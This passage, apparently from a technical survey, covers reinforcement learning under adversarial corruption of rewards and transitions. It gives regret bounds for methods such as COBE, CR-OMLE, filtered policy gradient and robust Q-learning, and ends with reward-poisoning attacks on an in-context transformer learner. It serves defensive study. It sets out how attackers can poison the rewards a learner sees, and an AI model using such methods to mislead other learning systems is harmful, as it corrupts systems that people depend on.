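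With a million episodes, and ignoring factors that depend on the MDP's size, the first four copies assume corruption budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. Suppose C∞ is 5,000. The fourth copy plays in one episode out of 16, so it receives about 310 units of corruption, and its bonus allows for 640. The first copy's bonus also allows for about 640, but it may receive 2,500. The first copy's wrong assumption does harm only if it leads to bad policies, and in that case the copy's estimated reward falls behind the fourth copy's and BASIC stops.

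In the earlier account of model selection, a copy chosen with probability p contributed regret of order √(T/p), which made the bounds of EXP3.P and CORRAL so large. COBE has the same factor, but it chooses the smallest adequate copy with probability about √T/C∞. This makes √(T/p) about √(C∞√T), which is at most the average of C∞ and √T. The second contribution is the copy's corruption allowance, of order √T, divided by p, which gives C∞. Both contributions are therefore at most of order √T + C∞. Wei and colleagues note that in earlier methods, which chose copies deterministically, each copy had to allow for the whole corruption budget.

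### Less regret when one policy is clearly best

COBE's guarantee is of order √T even on an easy, uncorrupted MDP, the general limit for masters that Pacchiano and colleagues proved. An extension called G-COBE avoids this limit by using the copies to identify the best policy, then testing that policy against all the others:

1. Run BASIC for a trial period whose length is proportional to the square of the smallest assumed budget. If it finishes without stopping early, take the policy that the copy with that budget played most often as the candidate. Once the budget exceeds a large enough multiple of 1/Δ + C∞, the candidate is the best policy with high probability.
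2. Play the candidate most of the time, and otherwise a challenger that runs COBE on all the other policies. If the estimated gap is Δ̂, the challenger gets on the order of 1/Δ̂² episodes in each period, however long the period is.
3. If the rewards show that Δ̂ is too large or too small, change it by a factor of 1.25 and start a new period. If Δ̂ falls below its initial value, return to step 1 with a doubled budget.
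4. Once the assumed budget reaches order √T, run COBE for the remaining episodes.

If the candidate is the best policy, the challenger adds regret of about Δ in each of its 1/Δ² episodes, for a total of order 1/Δ. The regret bound is min(1/Δ, √T) + C∞, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the MDP. This bound requires a fixed starting state and a single best policy.

Here Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies, which can be very small in an MDP. In the checkout example, one visitor in fifty reaches the page. If choosing the wrong offer there loses 0.1, the two policies differ by 0.002, so 1/Δ is 500. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and only the √T bound applies. Read literally, the definition treats two policies as tied if they differ only in a state that neither reaches. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a finer measure of the gaps could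 replace 1/Δ.

The constants make this bound useful only for extremely long runs. With a million episodes, the term written as 1/Δ is actually at least 4.4 million/Δ, while regret cannot exceed one million because the total reward in each episode is at most 1.

### What changes if the adversary sees the policy

In Wei and colleagues' protocol, the adversary chooses each episode's corruption using the history of earlier episodes, before the learner draws a copy and its policy. If the adversary saw the policy first, it could direct its budget at rarely used copies, as it can at the slower layers of the multi-layer race, and step 2 of BASIC would fail.

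No method can achieve the √T + C bound when the corruption budget is unknown. An MDP with one state and one step is a bandit whose arms are the policies, so the attack theorem applies. If a learner has regret of order √T without corruption, its regret bound under corruption must include an additive term of at least order C².

Measuring corruption by the largest change to any arm makes no difference, because the adversary in that theorem changes only the arm the learner plays. Wei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a C² term is unavoidable against an adversary that sees the action.

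### Why linear processes are harder

Linear MDPs need more than a larger bonus, as Wei and colleagues show with a linear bandit in which the available actions change over time. In a version with illustrative numbers, the single feature has a true weight of 1. For the first 100 rounds, the learner chooses between feature values of −1 and 1, and the adversary reports rewards as if the weight were −1, for a total corruption of 200. After that, all rewards are genuine, but the learner chooses between −0.01 and 0.01.

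The false rewards lead least squares to an estimate near −1. Each later observation counts 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, as much as an early one, so the estimate takes a million rounds to become positive. Until then the learner picks the wrong action and loses 0.02 per round, or about 20,000 in total. Widening the confidence interval has no effect, because the interval is symmetric about the estimate and the optimistic choice is always the action with the higher estimated reward.

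For linear MDPs, COBE with copies of LSVI-UCB is computationally efficient, but its corruption term is C^r, the measure based on squared corruptions. C^r is at most of order √(C∞T), so the regret bound is √((1+C∞)T). Using copies of VARLin instead gives a regret bound of √T + C∞. But VARLin limits the influence of observations with an elaborate form of clipping, which is computationally inefficient and makes the bound grow quickly with the number of features.

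### Weighting by uncertainty in MDPs

CW-OFUL solves the example efficiently by giving less weight to observations of uncertain actions. With λ = 1 and a known budget of 200, the 100 false observations have a combined weight of about 0.56 instead of 100. Genuine observations outweigh them after about 8,300 rounds, in which the learner loses about 170 instead of 20,000.

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extended this weighting to MDPs whose values need not be linear. The learner has a class of candidate functions that predict an action's value in a state. Working backward from the last step, it fits a function at each step to the observed rewards plus the estimated values of the next states, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. A false reward or transition distorts the sum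 being fitted, so the same weights limit the effect of either.

A linear learner measures uncertainty with the matrix Σ, which a general class of functions does not have. Instead, let f̂ be the fitted function and z a new state-action pair. The uncertainty at z is the largest value, over all functions f in the class, of

|f̂(z) − f(z)| / √(λ + Σⱼ (f̂(zⱼ) − f(zⱼ))²/σⱼ),

where the sum runs over past observations. The ratio is large if two functions that agree on the past data could still differ greatly at z. The learner divides the squared error of each observation by σ = max(1, uncertainty/α), which is the reciprocal of CW-OFUL's weight.

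The eluder dimension replaces the number of features in the bound. It is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which each new pair can still reveal a difference between functions that nearly agree on all the earlier ones. For functions of d features, it is about d if they are linear and about d² if they are quadratic. If every state-action pair has its own unrelated value, the dimension is the number of pairs, because observing one pair gives no information about the others.

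With a known corruption budget C, regret is of order √(TH·D·log N) + D·C, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps and N is the number of functions needed to approximate the function class. The adversary acts after it sees the action, and according to Ye and colleagues, C then needs to count only corruption at the state-action pairs the learner visits, if regret is measured on the clean process. Their main definition is stricter and limits corruption along every possible sequence of pairs.

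The method is efficient whenever the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently. Wei and colleagues had combined COBE with GOLF, which covers a wider range of function classes and does not need the budget. But its corruption term is C^r, and its planning step is intractable in general.

### Learning the transition probabilities directly

A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities themselves and then plans with them. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, developed CR-OMLE for this setting, assuming that the learner already knows the rewards. The adversary sees the state and action before it changes the probabilities of the next state. In each episode, CR-OMLE does the following:

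1. From the models that remain plausible, choose the one that promises the highest reward, and follow its best policy.
2. Measure the uncertainty of each visited state-action pair by how far plausible models can disagree about the next state there, relative to their disagreement on past data.
3. Find the model that gives the observed transitions the highest likelihood, with less weight on transitions from uncertain pairs.
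4. Keep every model whose weighted log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best.

One false transition could rule out the true model if that model gave the transition almost no probability. To prevent this, the analysis assumes that every candidate model's probability for a transition is within a factor of B of the true one. A single observation can then shift the comparison between a candidate and the true model by at most log B.

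Corruption is the largest relative change to the probability of any next state. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of two pages went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the rarer page became five times as likely, so the corruption is 4, whereas the sum of absolute changes was 0.8. The adversary can't send the learner to a state that was impossible under the true probabilities.

For a linear MDP with d features and a finite list of candidate models, regret is of order

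H·log B·√(Td·log(number of models)) + dCH,

up to further logarithms. The budget C applies to each step separately, so corruption over all H steps can add up to CH. The factor H in the second term therefore reflects how the paper counts corruption.

No learner can improve the order of this second term, even if it knows C. For d ≥ 2, H ≥ 3 and enough episodes, there is a linear MDP on which every learner has expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64. This lower bound grows at the same rate as dCH in d, H and C, but its constant is much smaller. With d = H = 10 and C = 100, the bound is about 112 while dCH is 10,000, so it does not prove that the adversary can cause regret of 10,000.

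When the budget is unknown, CR-OMLE uses a fixed tolerance, as CW-OFUL does. Ignoring dependence on the number of models, a tolerance of order √(T/d) preserves the rate achieved without corruption. CR-OMLE also has to search the whole model class in every episode, which is impractical when the class is large. Ye and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty from the disagreement between several separately trained models, but leave a practical version to future work.

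### Why transitions need a limit and rewards do not

If an opponent can choose entirely new rewards in every episode but the transitions stay fixed, a learner can still keep its regret on those rewards to order √T. This is possible because each policy reaches each state with the same probability in every episode, so what the learner observes under one policy helps it evaluate others. If the opponent can also choose the transitions freely, observations under one policy no longer help the learner evaluate others in this way.

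Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, extend a 2021 lower bound by Tian and colleagues with the following construction:

1. At each step, one of two states is good and the other is bad. The opponent reassigns these roles at random for every step of every episode.
2. A secret sequence of H actions is correct. The correct action takes the learner from the good state to the next good state, and any other action takes it to the bad state. From there it always moves to the next bad state.
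3. A learner that plays the whole sequence correctly has a slightly smaller chance of a loss at the end.

Since the roles change at random, the learner cannot tell from a state whether its actions so far were correct. It has to treat every action sequence as a separate arm of a bandit, which gives A^H arms. Regret is therefore at least of order √(A^H·T), or √(A^H·S·T) with S states. Over ten steps, A^H is 1,024 with two actions and ten billion with ten, so a million episodes are far too few in the second case.

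The opponent in this construction doesn't have to react to the learner, so hiding the learner's choices from it would not help. If the learner saw all the transition probabilities after each episode, regret would no longer have to grow exponentially with H. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013, however, that keeping regret sublinear in T is computationally hard even then.

Limiting the corruption of transitions avoids this problem. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) obtains regret of order √T + C^P with arbitrary losses. Like the earlier C^p, C^P sums the largest change to the transition probabilities at each step, but it measures the changes from the fixed transition function that minimizes the total.

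The learner estimates the loss of a state-action pair by dividing the observed loss by an upper estimate of the probability of reaching that pair. It widens the confidence intervals for the transitions by an amount proportional to C^P divided by the number of visits. Corrupted transitions can still make the best policy's loss look too high, especially in states the learner rarely reaches. A bonus proportional to each episode's corruption would compensate for this, but the learner does not know how the adversary distributes the corruption across episodes.

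Jin and colleagues solve this with an "amortized" bonus. One episode's corruption is at most 2H, so a total of C^P can fully corrupt at most C^P/(2H) episodes. For each state, the learner groups episodes by its estimated probability of reaching that state, with estimates in a group differing by at most a factor of two. In the first C^P/(2H) episodes of each group (50 episodes if H = 10 and C^P = 1,000), it applies a bonus large enough for full corruption. The total bonus is then large enough even if the corruption occurs in other episodes. A model-selection procedure extends the √T + C^P bound to the case where C^P is unknown.

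This regret is measured on the corrupted process. It differs from clean regret by at most the order of the total corruption of losses and transitions, so the bound on clean regret has the same form as COBE's. Jin and colleagues say that their result implies that of Wei and colleagues, but the adversary in Jin and colleagues' setting decides everything before the first episode, whereas Wei and colleagues' adversary reacts to earlier episodes.

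Limiting total corruption is of little use if one step can be corrupted in every episode, because C^P then grows linearly with T. Schlisselberg and colleagues consider this case, allowing arbitrary transitions at Λ of the H steps while the others stay fixed, as in a network with one compromised router. The learner keeps a separate record for each possible outcome of the arbitrary steps. Given that outcome, the probability of reaching a later state depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions, so the learner can combine data from different episodes.

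If the arbitrary steps are consecutive, an inefficient algorithm has regret of order H√(T·S³·A^(Λ+1)), up to logarithms and smaller terms, against the best policy that uses only the current state. With ten actions, ten steps and one arbitrary step, the power of A under the root falls from ten billion to 100. A second algorithm, also for consecutive steps, has regret of order H√(T·S^(Λ+2)·A^(Λ+1)) against policies that may use the whole history of the episode. (The abstract gives this bound with one fewer power of S than the theorem.) Both algorithms need to know which steps are arbitrary. If these are unknown, a method that tries all possible sets of Λ steps adds regret of order T^(2/3).

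### Policy optimisation with false losses

When the transitions are fixed but unknown and only the losses are corrupted, the learner can improve its policy state by state. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) treats each state as a bandit problem in which an action's loss includes the expected losses that follow it. The learner updates the action probabilities in each state by FTRL, the family that includes Tsallis-INF. It also adds an exploration bonus and corrects for errors in the estimated transitions.

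The adversary chooses each episode's losses from past observations, without seeing the learner's new random draws, so it is a weak adversary. C∞ here is the expected sum, over all steps and episodes, of the largest change to any loss. Regret on the observed losses is of order U + √(U·C∞), plus a smaller term that grows only as (log T)². If the learner sees losses only along its own path,

U = H²S⁴A(log T)²/Δ_min.

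If the learner sees the whole loss function after each episode, S² replaces S⁴. Δ_min is the smallest expected increase in loss from taking one wrong action and then following the best policy. As with Tsallis-INF, clean regret may be larger by 2C∞, so the bound on clean regret is of order U + C∞. The learner doesn't need to know the budget.

Even a small MDP with 20 states, two actions, ten steps and Δ_min = 0.1 has a U of about 61 billion at a million episodes, while total loss cannot exceed ten million. An earlier method by Dann and colleagues (2023) had a U smaller by a factor of S²/H², which is 4 here. Li and colleagues accept the larger U to get bounds that also improve when the losses are small or change slowly.

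The table leaves out logarithms and, unless shown, factors that depend on the size of the MDP.

| Method | Adversary | What the corruption measure counts | Budget | Regret | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-COBE, tabular (Wei and colleagues) | weak | largest change per episode to rewards and transitions | unknown | min(1/Δ, √T) + C∞ | yes |
| COBE with LSVI-UCB, linear | weak | the same | unknown | √((1+C∞)T) | yes |
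| COBE with VARLin, linear | weak | the same | unknown | √T + C∞ | no |
| Weighted regression (Ye and colleagues) | strong | changes at visited pairs, limited at each step | known | √(TH·D·log N) + D·C | if the regression is |
| CR-OMLE, linear (Ye and colleagues) | strong | relative changes to transitions at visited pairs, limited at each step | known, or a fixed tolerance | H√(Td·log(number of models)) + dCH | only for small model classes |
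| Amortized bonus (Jin and colleagues) | oblivious | changes to transitions only; losses are arbitrary | unknown | √T + C^P, on the corrupted process | yes, for a known budget |
| Consecutive arbitrary steps (Schlisselberg and colleagues) | sets each episode's process before it starts | number of arbitrary steps, Λ | steps known | H√(T·S³·A^(Λ+1)), on the actual process | no |
| Policy optimisation (Li and colleagues) | weak | largest change to losses at each step; transitions are fixed | unknown | U + √(U·C∞), on the corrupted losses | yes |

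## When a fixed share of the data is corrupted

Most of the guarantees so far are useful only if total corruption grows more slowly than T. If an adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of the data, extra data eventually stops helping. In the ten-arm example, suppose the learner plays all arms equally often and a strong adversary turns one in six of the best arm's successes into failures. The adversary corrupts only one round in a hundred, but the arm's observed mean falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the same as the others'. Because the adversary can continue indefinitely, regret grows in proportion to T. The learner therefore aims instead for a policy whose value falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount that depends on ε.

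### A distance that more data cannot remove

Zhang and colleagues study a strong adversary that can falsify every reward and next state in at most a fraction ε of the episodes. They measure a policy by its discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1. A policy that earns 1 at every step then has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

No learner can be sure of getting closer to the best policy than order ε/(1 − γ). The proof compares two processes:

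1. Each episode starts with a choice between two actions. Both lead either to a good state, which pays 1 forever, or to a bad state, which pays nothing.
2. Action 2 leads to the good state with probability 1/2. Action 1 does so with probability (1 − ε)/2 in process A and (1 + ε)/2 in process B. The better action is therefore different in the two processes, and the wrong choice loses ε/(2(1 − γ)).
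3. In process A, the adversary turns some of action 1's bad outcomes into good ones, so that the action looks as it would in process B. This takes at most a share ε of the episodes on average, and in at least half of all runs the adversary stays within its limit.
4. In those runs the learner cannot tell the processes apart and can only guess. In one of them, it therefore chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/4, however many episodes it has seen.

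With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 per cent, the unavoidable loss is 0.05 out of a possible 10.

### Why natural policy gradient withstands bounded rewards

Natural policy gradient (NPG) improves a policy iteratively. Each iteration runs the current policy for many episodes and uses least squares to fit a linear function that predicts an action's value, including later rewards, from its features. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × predicted value) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is the EXP3 update applied in every state, with a least-squares fit in place of importance weighting.

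If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, unmodified NPG gets within order √ε of the best policy without knowing ε. Bounded rewards limit how far one episode can shift the fit, so a share ε of false episodes adds at most order ε to the average squared error of the predictions. The loss in policy value grows with the square root of this error, which gives √ε. Concentrating the corruption in a few iterations doesn't help the adversary because, with the square root, each additional false episode in the same iteration does less harm.

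For a process with separate states and A actions, the distance is of order

√(Aκε/(1 − γ)^5),

where κ measures how poorly the learner's starting states and actions cover the states that the best policy visits. Its smallest value is about 1. The theorem assumes that κ is small, which rules out the rarely tried actions that strong adversaries exploited in bandits. Even then, the bound is weak for long horizons. With two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it exceeds the largest possible value of 10 once ε is above 1 in 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

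Zhang and colleagues also analyse a method that finds good starting points on its own by rewarding visits to unfamiliar states. Its distance from optimal performance is of order d²ε^(1/7) for d features, and its settings depend on ε. They remark that this bound becomes vacuous once d reaches order ε^(−2/3), which is about 22 at 1 per cent corruption. However, the formula already reaches 1 at d = ε^(−1/14), which is about 1.4 at the same corruption level.

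### Filtering out episodes that pull too hard

A single reward of minus one billion can ruin a least-squares fit, so NPG's guarantee fails when false rewards have no limit. Filtered policy gradient (FPG) replaces least squares with SEVER, a method from robust statistics that discards suspicious episodes:

1. Fit the linear function to the remaining episodes.
2. For each episode, compute the gradient of its squared error, which measures how strongly and in which direction the episode pulls on the fit.
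3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. Score each episode by its squared deviation from the average gradient in that direction.
4. If the average score is below a set threshold, stop. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between 0 and the highest score, discard every episode that reaches it, and start again.

An episode with an enormous false reward scores near the top, so almost any cutoff removes it. Smaller false rewards can survive, and under the guarantee they can raise the average squared error to order √ε instead of ε. The distance from the best policy is then of order ε^(1/4), so halving it requires reducing the corruption by a factor of 16. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much a better method could narrow the gap between ε^(1/4) and the lower limit of ε.

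They tested a neural-network version on six simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark. In 1 per cent of episodes, the adversary reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by δ. For each learner, it used the most harmful of seven values of δ from 1 to 64. TRPO, a standard relative of NPG and the basis for this version of FPG, failed in all six tasks. FPG performed about as well under attack as TRPO did when there was no attack. Each result is an average of three runs.

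In another test with δ = 100, TRPO learned to make the simulated cheetah run backwards, probably because the corruption reversed the sign of the average reward. If the reward is multiplied by −100 in one episode in a hundred, the average is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 times the genuine reward, so the learner raises the average by lowering the genuine reward. At δ = 64 the average is still positive, at 0.35 times the genuine reward, so TRPO's failure there probably comes from the large variation that the false rewards add.

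On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, the attack did not harm TRPO when δ was 4 or less, which fits the theorem for bounded rewards. FPG's filter caught a larger share of the false episodes as δ grew. The attack varied only the size of the false rewards, so the experiments do not test FPG against rewards designed to pass the filter.

### An adversary that cannot choose its moment

In the Huber model, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the adversary gets an opportunity to falsify each observation with probability ε, independently of everything else. It may know the whole history and report any value, but it cannot save its corruption for the observations that matter most.

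With ε = 1 per cent in the ten-arm example, such an adversary can lower the best arm's observed mean only to 0.594 and raise the others' to 0.505. Most of the 0.1 gap remains, whereas the adversary at the start of this discussion removed all of it with the same share of corruption. The difference is greater for actions the learner seldom takes. If an action occurs in one step out of 1,000, an adversary that chooses which steps to corrupt can falsify every observation of it with a tenth of its 1 per cent allowance, whereas under the Huber model about 99 per cent of those observations stay genuine.

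### Q-learning with false rewards and false states

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each state-action pair. After each step, it moves the entry for the current pair towards the observed reward plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study this method when the rewards follow the Huber model. A fixed policy chooses the actions, so the learner does not have to decide how to explore. The paper bounds the largest error in the table.

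Their method, Robust Async-Q, stores all the rewards it has observed for each pair and replaces the latest reward with a trimmed mean. Half of the stored rewards determine a lower and an upper cutoff, and the method averages the rewards in the other half that fall between them. Trimming can occasionally fail, so a second check replaces any implausibly large average with 0. After T steps, the error is of order 1/√T plus a term that does not shrink with more data,

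σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)),

where σ bounds the size and spread of genuine rewards and λ is the share of steps that go to the least-visited pair. The learner needs to know λ and an upper bound on ε.

Maity and Mitra prove that no method can guarantee an error below order σ√ε/(1 − γ). The square root arises because genuine rewards may be extreme. Rewards that lie σ/√ε from the usual value and occur with probability ε move the mean by σ√ε but add only about σ² to the variance. The learner can't distinguish these rewards from false ones, so it can't determine whether to count them. If genuine rewards have no random variation, most observations of each pair show the exact reward, and the median recovers it for any ε below 1/2.

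The lower bound has no factor of 1/λ. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, remove this factor from the upper bound and allow the adversary to falsify the observed next state as well as the reward. Their method, BR-Async-Q, divides the steps into batches. The learner keeps the table fixed during each batch while it collects observations for every pair, then updates the whole table once, using robust averages of the rewards and of the next states' values.

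If ε_R is the corruption probability for rewards and ε_S the one for next states, the error that remains with unlimited data is of the order of the larger of

σ√ε_R/(1 − γ) and σε_S/(1 − γ)².

The second term has no square root because the learner limits each next-state value to a known range, so a share ε_S of false values can move the average only in proportion to ε_S. But the range grows with the horizon, and errors in the table feed into later updates, so the term has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). If both probabilities are 1 per cent, the two terms are equal at γ = 0.9, and false states do more harm at longer horizons.

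As Maity and Mitra note, the factor of 1/λ can disappear only because chance spreads the corruption evenly over all pairs. Rare pairs still slow the learner down, because each batch must contain enough visits to every pair. With ten equally common pairs, γ = 0.9 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the theorem applies only after about 4.8 million steps.

The simulations used 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5, with false rewards of minus one million or minus 100 million. Ordinary Q-learning ended with large errors, while BR-Async-Q settled near the true values. Some runs had 20 per cent corruption, although the published trimming rule works only up to about 8 per cent. False rewards this large are the easiest to trim, and γ = 0.5 keeps the factors of 1/(1 − γ) small.

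| Method | What the adversary may falsify | Order of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| NPG | a share ε of episodes, with bounded rewards | √ε |
| FPG | a share ε of episodes, with any rewards | ε^(1/4) |
| Robust Async-Q | each reward with probability ε | σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)) |
| BR-Async-Q | each reward and next state with probability ε | σ√ε/(1 − γ) or σε/(1 − γ)², whichever is larger |

For NPG and FPG, the table leaves out the dependence on the process, and error means the loss in policy value. For the other two, error means the largest error in the value table.

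### Training a learner against attackers

These methods have to work for any process that meets their assumptions, but a learner that faces many similar tasks can instead be trained on typical ones. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) takes this approach with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPT is a neural network that reads the history of actions and rewards so far and predicts the best action. Its parameters stay fixed during a new task, so it learns about the task only from this history, and false rewards there can make its predictions wrong.

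Sasnauskas and colleagues trained DPT and a set of attackers at the same time, and called the result AT-DPT. They used 200 bandits, each with its own attacker and five arms whose means were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each game lasted 500 rounds. In each round, the attacker could falsify the reward with probability 0.4 by adding a fixed amount that depended on the arm. A penalty kept the Euclidean norm of the five amounts from going far above a budget of 3. An attacker that used its whole budget on one arm could move that arm's average reward by 1.2, more than any possible gap between two arms' means.

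The table gives average clean regret on new bandits. Choosing at random would lose about 167.

| Learner | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Attacker trained against this learner | Random amounts | No corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 102.9 | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
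| UCB | 104.1 | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with trimmed means, tuned | 86.0 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

A worst-case theorem would not have predicted AT-DPT's result. The researchers estimate total corruption in these games at about 120, which makes the term KC about 600, more than the roughly 500 that regret can normally reach. Robust Thompson sampling did worse than the ordinary version when they set its assumed corruption to 120, and did better only when they lowered it to 0.5. AT-DPT does better partly because it has learned what genuine rewards and typical attacks look like in this family of tasks.

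However, the trained attackers are not the worst possible. Every learner in the table lost more to an attacker trained against some other learner than to its own, and corruption by random amounts hurt AT-DPT more than any trained attacker did. One explanation is that trained attackers tend to target good arms, which helps AT-DPT identify them. This fits the results for linear bandits with two features and ten actions, where AT-DPT's regret was 2.5 under attack, 3.9 without corruption and 5.3 with random amounts. The robust linear method used for comparison had a regret of 37.5 under the same attack.

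AT-DPT also did well in a five-by-five grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. When each learner faced attackers trained against it, AT-DPT collected an average reward of 242 per episode, NPG 229 and DPT 144. NPG's good result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, since the attacker could change a reward by at most 1. NPG had already trained for 100 episodes in the same grid, while AT-DPT had no experience of it. Without corruption, DPT did better, collecting 307 to AT-DPT's 267.

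How well AT-DPT resists corruption depends on the attacks used in training. The regret of the version trained on fixed amounts rose from 23 to 88, about the same as Thompson sampling's, when the attacker was itself a transformer that could react to earlier rounds of a bandit game. Training against reactive attackers lowered this to 37 but raised regret without corruption from 14 to 21. A version trained with a budget of 1 had a regret of 70 against random amounts with a budget of 5, compared with 42 for UCB with trimmed means.

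Training also requires someone to supply the best action for each task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of these actions with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. They suggest that AT-DPT approximates a Bayesian learner that allows for the attacker's behaviour, but they have not proved that training reaches such a solution. The trimmed mean in Robust Async-Q, by contrast, has a proven error bound for any values the adversary reports, as long as the times when it can report them are random.
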